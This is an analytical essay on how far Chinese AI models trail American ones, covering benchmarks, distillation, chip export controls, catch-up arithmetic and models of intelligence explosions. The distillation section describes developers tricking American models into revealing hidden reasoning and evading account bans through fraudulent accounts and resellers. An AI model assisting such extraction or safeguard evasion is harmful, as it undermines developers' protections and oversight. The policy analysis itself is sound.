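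In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap on cyber tasks, with leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.2's successor.

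| Chinese model | Ability tested | Months behind the American frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Cyber | About 4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | General | About 4.5 | Calculated from Epoch AI data |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | General | 2 when its weights came out, 3 by December | Raschka |

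The general scores suggest that China's best models gained ground during 2026. The evidence is not strong, because the rows come from different tests and the last row may partly reflect good timing.

A general score can also hide a large gap in one field. Kimi K3 ranked near the top on general tests, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it far behind on cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

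### What distorts the measurements

Some tests have become too easy to tell the leading models apart. In CAISI's July evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Mythos Preview 80.1. Averaging many easy tests with a few hard ones would make the two models look close. Replacing the easy tests solves this but makes results harder to compare from year to year.

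Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, or train it on the answers by accident. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that could not have leaked into its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tuning is a likely reason, though the private tests may also cover harder skills. American developers have the same incentives to tune their models, so public scores overstate China's relative position only if Chinese developers tune more.

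Public tests miss models that companies have not released. In CAISI's July evaluation, the restricted Mythos Preview beat every other model at developing exploits. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system built on another unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that dated from 2008. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but Moonshot published its best model's weights within two weeks of unveiling it. The real American lead is therefore probably longer than public tests show, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

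Two models with the same score can differ greatly in cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is half the price of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 per token, the unit of text a model processes. But a model with a low price per token can still be expensive per task if it uses many tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came second on a private test of office work, close behind Fable 5, but cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. DeepSeek V4, however, was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks in CAISI's tests, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Cost matters more to a country with little compute, because every expensive task uses up capacity that it can't easily replace.

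High scores don't guarantee useful work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI, but when Epoch gave them tasks from its own staff's work, neither met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, an article by Hong (2026). Scores are an even less direct measure of national capability, which also depends on how many people and machines can use the model and what they can do with its output.

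Secret military systems are the hardest to assess. A government could have much better models than any company, although Segal notes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran, which suggests that they depend on commercial models. Outsiders can't see how well each country has connected such models to its sensors, targeting data and weapons. A Chinese system built on a model six months older than its American counterpart's could be better at finding ships if engineers had trained it on better radar data.

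### How large a lead each version of the claim needs

The United States could gain power relative to China without a large lead in model quality. If American and Chinese models were equally good and needed the same compute per task, the United States could still do about seven times as much work with them, as long as both countries used their compute equally well. Each country's share of compute is therefore a more informative measure of relative gain than the number of months by which American models lead. The case for a relative gain would weaken if China's share of compute rose sharply or if its models came to need several times less compute per task.

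Lasting American primacy depends on keeping the lead through many generations of models. Since 2023 the frontier has stayed American, though no single model has led for long. That is encouraging for the United States, but three years is a short record from which to predict decades. The case for lasting primacy would be stronger if the gap on private tests grew over several release cycles, and much weaker if a Chinese model topped the ECI for the first time.

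The public lead in AI is much shorter than the military lead needed for a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War implies a military lead of at least 20 years. To turn a six-month AI lead into a 20-year military lead, weapons research would have to run at 40 times its normal pace. With a three-month lead, it would have to run at 80 times that pace. Manufacturing would also have to keep up. A longer secret lead would reduce the required speed-up, but even a one-year lead would require research to run at 20 times its normal pace.

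When AI progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even if the lead in months stays the same. A four-month lead equaled about 5 ECI points at the old rate of progress and about 9 at the rate between June and November 2026.

The decisive version also needs a specific gap in ability, of the kind Bauschard describes, that lasts long enough to act on. In July, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control in any of the 41 browser tests, which looked like such a gap. By November, however, GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each in Epoch's tests, Bogaart and colleagues report. The tests differed, so they do not measure exactly how fast China caught up, but they suggest that an American advantage in one kind of cyberattack may have lasted only a few months.

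## How quickly rivals can catch up

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier for three years with a small fraction of America's compute. They invented some of their own methods, and they also used American ideas, American-designed chips and the outputs of American models. How long a lead lasts depends on which of these matters most, because the United States can restrict some of them but can do almost nothing about others.

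### How capability spreads

Published research is the oldest way for rivals to catch up. When a developer publishes a better training method, any rival with enough compute can adopt it. But leading developers now publish less that rivals can use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the non-profit METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI and Anthropic have since published curves showing how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. Rivals can use these curves to judge how good the models are, but can learn very little from them about how to build one.

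A rival can alter an open-weight model, or train another model on its answers, without knowing how the developer made it. Because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, they spread capability more among Chinese companies, and from China to third countries, than from America to China. Model size limits this spread. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) think most companies would struggle to run it themselves.

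Researchers who change employers or countries bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. The founder of Moonshot, a Chinese company, studied AI in the United States. Such moves are usually legal, so governments have few ways to stop them. It is hard to estimate how many months they save a rival.

China could catch up at once by stealing a copy of the best American model, but the copy would be out of date within months, and China would need chips to run it. Stolen training methods might be more useful, because Chinese developers could build on them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND study to argue that American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a state. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding,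 a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres while working with Chinese firms. Public cases like this one are a poor guide to how much China has gained from theft, because undetected thefts never reach court.

Chinese developers also invent new techniques. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. This is the company's own claim, but even a partial success would matter, because American restrictions can't stop Chinese developers from using what they have already invented.

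### Distillation

American officials now cite distillation, the training of one model on a stronger one's answers, as a main reason for China's progress. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways Chinese developers can use an American model. They can have it write training problems and solutions, trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from their data, or have it grade their own model's answers. Grading becomes more valuable as tasks get harder, since almost any model can check a sum but only a very good one can judge a rewritten program. This work also runs on American computers, which frees scarce Chinese chips for other uses and so offsets part of the effect of chip controls.

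The known campaigns are large. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax. The companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its reasoning model R1. If the three companies split the tokens from Claude equally, each would have 50 billion to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1. That is a lot of valuable data, but CNAS overstates the difference when it says that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger.

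Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 went further, naming six Chinese companies and describing distillation as the core of their strategy. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as a new round of technology controls driven by American unease about Chinese open models. American officials may well have that motive, but it doesn't weaken the evidence of distillation.

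Distillation's contribution to any one model is harder to measure. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, the three agencies accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. The accusation and the denial could both be true, because Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last weeks of K3's training. Older American models could have contributed for longer, since the agencies say Moonshot's campaign dates back to at least mid-2025.

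To measure the gain from distillation directly, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Test scores are ambiguous. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This could be because Chinese developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

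A better test began when American companies improved their defences. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One anonymous account of one late model is weak evidence, but it fits the agencies' view better than Moonshot's.

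Blocking distillation completely will be difficult. Chinese resellers known as transfer stations offer access to American models through bought accounts and foreign servers, and they mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales, and that one relay service lists banned accounts among its normal business costs. American companies see only the traffic on their own systems, and they are slow to share information with each other because of privacy promises and legal doubts. A company can withhold a model, as Anthropic has done with some of its strongest ones, but it loses the income from selling it.

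Copying also stops helping once the follower catches up, because there is nothing better left to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an American slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. A forecaster who assumes China would keep its present speed during an American pause probably overstates the danger of pausing.

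### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much faster rate for recent models.

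Ho and colleagues use the method behind the ECI to give each model a capability score, C, and relate it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each containing models of different sizes built with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b has risen by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore rises by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much compute to reach the same level a year later. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The central estimate is 4 using only LLaMA 2 and 20 using only LLaMA 3.1.

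Newer information from Anthropic suggests that the true figure may be above six. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so outsiders probably underestimated how much algorithms contributed. In a discussion of the disclosure on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one reader worried that developers with modest, unmonitored data centres might soon be able to train dangerous models. Another replied that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, because the disclosure covered only "most" models.

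### A catch-up calculation

Suppose the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The follower can match the leader's present model after t years, where

t = ln r ÷ ln g

If progress is sixfold a year, a follower with one fifth of the leader's compute needs about 0.9 years (ln 5 ÷ ln 6) to catch up. The table gives the wait in months for other values. Epoch AI's figures put American compute at close to 7 times China's. Parrack puts the national ratio at about 9, but only about 3.5 between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart.

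| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Efficiency gain of 1.7× a year | 3× a year | 6× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 28 months | 14 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 5 times | 36 months | 18 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 7 times | 44 months | 21 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 9 times | 50 months | 24 months | 15 months | 9 months |

A single company usually trains a model, so the ratio of computing power between laboratories is a better guide than the national ratio to when China can match that model. The national ratio is more useful for estimating how many copies each country can run afterwards.

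Uncertainty about efficiency affects how long rivals would take to catch up more than uncertainty about compute does. If the leader has 9 times as much compute as its rivals instead of 3.5 times, the catch-up time less than doubles. It becomes more than five times as long if efficiency improves at the slowest rate instead of the fastest.

The calculation assumes that the follower learns every new method immediately. Any delay adds to the total, so a follower that learned American methods six months late would need about 17 months instead of 11.

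It also assumes that the follower's compute stays the same, which is too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues find that the frontier has gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, of which algorithms would account for about 0.3. In their model, the remaining 0.25 implies that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If the follower's compute grew as fast, it would need only ln 5 ÷ ln 27 years, or about six months. That is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, though the agreement may be partly luck, because both growth rates are rough estimates.

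Some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design saves about 10 percent in a tiny training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would lose much less of the benefit than the tiny run does, but it could still need somewhat longer to catch up than the table suggests.

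By the time the follower matches the leader's present model, the leader will have a better one. If both have the same methods and their compute grows equally fast, the follower stays the same number of months behind indefinitely. Fast algorithmic progress therefore makes it hard for the United States to keep any particular capability to itself for much more than a year, but it does not by itself end the American lead. This is a much bigger problem for plans that need a long monopoly on one weapon than for plans that need only a constant lead.

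Finding new algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a follower with the same labour as the leader and a fifth of the compute would do its own research at about half the leader's speed. The exponents are guesses, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip shortage hurts a follower much more if it has to discover everything itself than if it can still learn from the leader, so chip controls and secrecy work better together than either does alone.

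### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It tightened the performance limits a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. The Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the earlier limits, in April 2025 but allowed them again that summer.

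DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 started the main dispute over whether the controls were working. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model from a few months earlier, at what appeared to be a very low cost. Critics concluded that the controls had failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the model was overhyped and said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. American security agencies now say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train both R1 and V3, the general model it built R1 on.

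DeepSeek's R1 is weak evidence for either side. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer should be able to match a six-month-old model with about 40 percent of the original compute, so normal progress would produce an equivalent that needs less compute within months. DeepSeek also trained V3, R1's base model, on Nvidia's H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until the US tightened its export rules in October 2023. R1's success therefore couldn't show whether the tighter rules would work.

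In early 2026 the Trump administration loosened the controls by allowing Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS warned that this threatened a key American advantage.

Chinese companies could also get restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them in other countries. In July the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Renting was a large gap in the controls, because the chips never had to enter China.

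A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

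The threshold is low for frontier training. It equals the rated performance of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could stay under the threshold at each of many data centres, but the rule counts linked centres together, and unlinked centres are poorly suited to training a single large model.

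Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, people familiar with its plans told The Business Times. Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later for the same reason. These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and companies that want the rule relaxed have an incentive to exaggerate the harm. They still suggest that Chinese chips can't yet replace the foreign ones.

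A longer wait between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were no further behind at release. Suppose Moonshot's models are two months behind when they come out. With a release every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With a release every twelve months, it grows from two months to fourteen and averages eight. China's overall lag would grow less than this if other Chinese companies released strong models in between.

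### Are the controls worth it?

In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), technology policy analyst Paul Triolo argues against US export controls. He argues that DeepSeek's success and Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China show how hard it is to slow Chinese firms. He puts the cost of the controls to American and allied chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. He also thinks the controls have blocked cooperation on AI safety and could lead Beijing to act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

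Most of these points concern whether the controls do more good than harm, and several could be correct even if the controls slow China considerably. His point about Huawei is directly about catching up. Cutting off foreign chips gives Chinese buyers a strong reason to buy inferior domestic ones, and their money helps Chinese manufacturers improve. If those manufacturers improve enough, the controls will have widened the gap in the 2020s but narrowed it later.

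Defenders reply by calling for limits on chipmaking equipment as well. Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS argue that limits on chips affect what China can buy now, while limits on equipment affect what it can produce for years. Triolo also argues that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with its military, but CNAS has newer evidence that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers, and that a psychological warfare unit aimed at Taiwan has worked on a DeepSeek-powered system.

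Nobody knows how large the gap between American and Chinese models would have been without the controls, so its small size doesn't prove that they failed. The best evidence that they have some effect is the effort Chinese companies make to get around them. Moonshot would have little reason to rent chips in Thailand if it could get enough of equal quality at home. But while the renting continued, the controls worked less well than their designers intended, and the distillation campaigns weakened them further.

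### Signs that the gap is widening or closing

The new rule and the better defences against distillation make 2027 a useful test. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release a successor to Kimi K3 around January 2027. A successor in July or later would fit the company's reported warning. A January release would prove little, because Moonshot may finish training the model before the licensing deadline in February. Later releases will be more informative.

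Private tests, on which open models have trailed by eight to ten months, are the best way to detect a change in quality. If Chinese models fell more than a year behind and stayed there for two or three release cycles, that would be good evidence that the restrictions work. If they stayed as close as they are now while using little foreign compute and little distillation, the most likely explanation would be that Chinese developers can now innovate quickly on their own, and the United States would have few ways left to protect its lead.

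If a Chinese model matched an ability that American companies had never sold access to, the match would be especially revealing because distillation could not explain it. Theft still could, so analysts would want to know whether the Chinese model worked the same way as the American one.

The main hardware figure to watch is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, including rented and smuggled chips. If Chinese chip production cut this ratio from 7 to 3.5, the wait in the table at sixfold progress would fall from 13 months to 8. Progress in chip factories is usually visible well before models trained on the chips appear, so it would give earlier warning than any benchmark.

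## Whether a short lead could grow into lasting dominance

A lead of a few months, minor in most industries, could matter far more in AI because being ahead may make it easier to get further ahead. The leader could use its models to help build better ones, or spend its AI earnings on more chips and wider use, which would increase those earnings further.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples going back a decade. AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a faster way to multiply matrices, and it now helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. Rendall and colleagues think the importance of coding agents in AI engineering may mean the early stages of an intelligence explosion have begun. The faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities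 Index between June and November 2026 fits that view.

Faster progress at AI companies doesn't prove that AI is driving it, since the companies were also adding compute. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute. Better evidence that AI is speeding up its own development would be a company whose progress sped up as AI took over more of the research while compute stayed flat.

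Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that fully automated research could set off runaway progress through better software alone, with no new chips. According to Davidson, the crucial question is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The reasoning behind this comes from growth economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then

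growth of A per year = k × A^(1 + p − q)

Here k is a constant that depends on compute, p measures how much extra researchers speed up the work, and q measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if p is larger than q, but more time if q is larger, in which case the explosion gradually ends.

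Sceptics expect diminishing returns or a bottleneck to slow AI progress. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Computer chips are the standard example, since steady improvement has taken more and more researchers and money. He also argues that the scarcest input tends to stall progress. Ege Erdil, who studies the economics of AI, stresses that experiments need compute, so a laboratory that gains a million AI researchers but no chips may not speed up much. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them.

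Tadepalli's model, in which research labour and compute matter about equally, falls between these positions. With the same compute, a laboratory would need about 7 times as much labour to make three years of progress in one year, and about 66 times as much to make ten years of progress. Copies of an AI researcher could plausibly supply either amount, so in this model compute slows the explosion but does not prevent it. If experiments limit progress more than the model assumes, even unlimited labour would bring only a limited gain.

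Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These are the authors' guesses, and the lower one suggests that even people who expect an explosion doubt the most extreme versions.

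Forecasts of the timing vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes an interview in which Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called human-level AI "probably three to five years away". The survey is the broadest of these sources, but it predates the progress of the past three years.

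### How explosive an explosion could be

In many models of an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Hardly anyone takes this literally, but it encourages the idea that whoever starts first wins everything. Ord shows that this result comes mostly from treating improvement as continuous. AI actually improves in rounds, and Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

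An old thought experiment shows why the minimum time for each round of improvement matters. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers let them make the next doubling in one year, then in six months, and so on. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. But if each round takes at least three months, speed can increase at most sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but always finite.

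Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but developing a better way of training takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He expects growth to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, continue at a high but steady rate, then level off as it nears some limit. He suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times. Falling generation times would be a much clearer warning than a rising benchmark score, because scores depend heavily on the scale the test's designers chose.

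### Leads in capability and leads in time

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual AI progress could produce a decisive strategic advantage. If AI brought something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was during the Industrial Revolution. He also thought the leader could probably keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries.

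He later withdrew that second step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in metres, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, the lead in time shrinks as everyone speeds up, though the leading companies' growing secrecy weakens this effect.

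An intelligence explosion would increase the advantage that a four-month lead provides. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. The ratio is 4 if efficiency doubles every two months, and 16 if it doubles every month. The ratio stops growing once progress settles at a steady rate, and falls back toward 1 as both countries approach the same limit. In Ord's sequence of phases, the leader's large advantage would therefore be temporary unless the leader used it to stop its rival.

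China has far fewer chips than the United States, which slows its research, so the American lead could grow in months as well as in capability. This chip gap is a better reason to expect a longer lead than the intelligence explosion itself.

Even a widening lead might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI able to overwhelm a rival equipped with today's AI might not overwhelm one whose AI is only a step behind. In their example, a country with level 30 AI might dominate a country with level 15 AI even if no one-level lead, such as 30 over 29, is enough. Comparing future American AI with the Chinese armed forces of 2026 therefore exaggerates the advantage, since China's forces would have nearly equal AI by then.

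The objection is weaker if AI progress is very fast, because a lot of progress could then happen in four months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up. They accept that better algorithms might avoid these diminishing returns, and they leave the question open. The objection would fail if a few months of progress were enough to give the leader a specific advantage of the kind Bauschard describes, such as the ability to find submarines.

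### The RAND model of economic feedback

A lead could also compound through the economy, without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds a mathematical model of a leader and a follower to find out when this would happen. The model tracks gaps between the two in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they deploy AI (Δz), in AI hardware (Δh) and in other capital per worker (Δκ). All the gaps are natural logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality and 4.6 means that the leader has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person is

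Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

where α is capital's share of income, set at 0.3. Suppose the leader is twice as good in technology and twice as good in deployment. Its income is about 2.6 times the follower's before investment responds, and 4 times once capital has fully caught up. With "fast capital" the adjustment is immediate, while with "slow capital" it happens gradually at the rate at which old capital wears out.

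Three equations describe how the other gaps change each year:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λx | Whether a technology gap shrinks (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
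| λz | How fast a deployment gap shrinks | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast a hardware gap shrinks | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The "min" and "max" terms are there because a country can't run more AI than its hardware allows. When the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, only the deployment that the hardware can support improves the technology, and τ pulls the deployment gap back down.

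Whether a lead lasts depends on what happens after the head start ends. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only when both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz − β × ρ > 0

The first condition is that the gaps shrink, on balance, when left alone. The second is that this shrinking outweighs the feedback loop in which better AI gets more use and more use makes the AI better. If either condition fails, even a tiny lead grows.

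### Two cases by hand

In Sytsma's "scaling wall" case, AI progress slows and rivals catch up. The case sets λx and λz at −0.25, β at 0.05 and ρ at 0.1. It meets both conditions, since λx + λz is negative (−0.5) and λxλz − βρ is positive (0.0575), so the lead disappears. The slowest-fading part of the lead halves about every four years.

In the "development flywheel" case, λx and λz are again −0.2, so the gaps would shrink quickly on their own, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The sum of λx and λz is −0.4, which meets the first condition. Their product minus βρ is 0.04 − 0.81 = −0.77, which fails the second, so the lead grows without any intelligence explosion. The gap, measured in logarithms, would at first double about once a year.

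Hardware would soon become the bottleneck in that case. The second condition then becomes λx × (λh + μ) − β × μ > 0. With λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.07. The condition fails, so the lead still grows, but the gap doubles only every four and a half years. A chip shortage here slows the leader but doesn't let the follower catch up, because the leader can use its higher income to buy more chips.

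This second route is most relevant to the United States, which already has far more AI chips than China. It works only if AI earns a lot of money, the earnings go into more hardware, and wide use of AI makes the next models better. Evidence that American companies' models improved faster because more customers used them would support it. So far that effect is hard to see, since Chinese companies with far fewer chips have stayed within months of American ones.

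### Where the upper bound comes from

The most important number in the simulations is the upper limit on λx, because a positive value lets a technology gap feed on itself. No historical technology provides an estimate, so Sytsma derives one from Eth and Davidson's work on automated research:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

AI software currently grows by 1.4 a year in natural logarithms, which means it doubles every six months. Automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4, or 4.2. Half of software progress counts toward the quality of technology, which reduces the extra growth to 2.1. A quarter of that remains as a gap after the follower has copied the rest. Sytsma rounds the result, 0.525, down to 0.5.

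The 0.25 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The speed-up is also uncertain, and Eth and Davidson's range of three to six would give values from 0.35 to 0.88. Another assumption is that the leader alone automates its research, which is doubtful if China is only months behind.

A more basic problem is that the calculation gives the amount that automated research adds to the gap each year, but the model multiplies λx by the size of the gap, Δx. These agree only when Δx is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. Above that, the model makes the gap grow faster than the calculation supports. With λx at 0.5 and nothing else affecting the gap, a tenfold technology gap would become a hundredfold gap in 1.4 years and a ten-thousandfold gap 1.4 years later.

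### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years and using randomly drawn values from the ranges in the table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. These months measure how long the head start lasted, not how far ahead the leader was. With an average draw, a three-month head start makes the leader's technology about 13 percent better, and a 24-month head start makes it about 2.7 times as good, before any feedback.

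| Head start | Capital | Lead disappears | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
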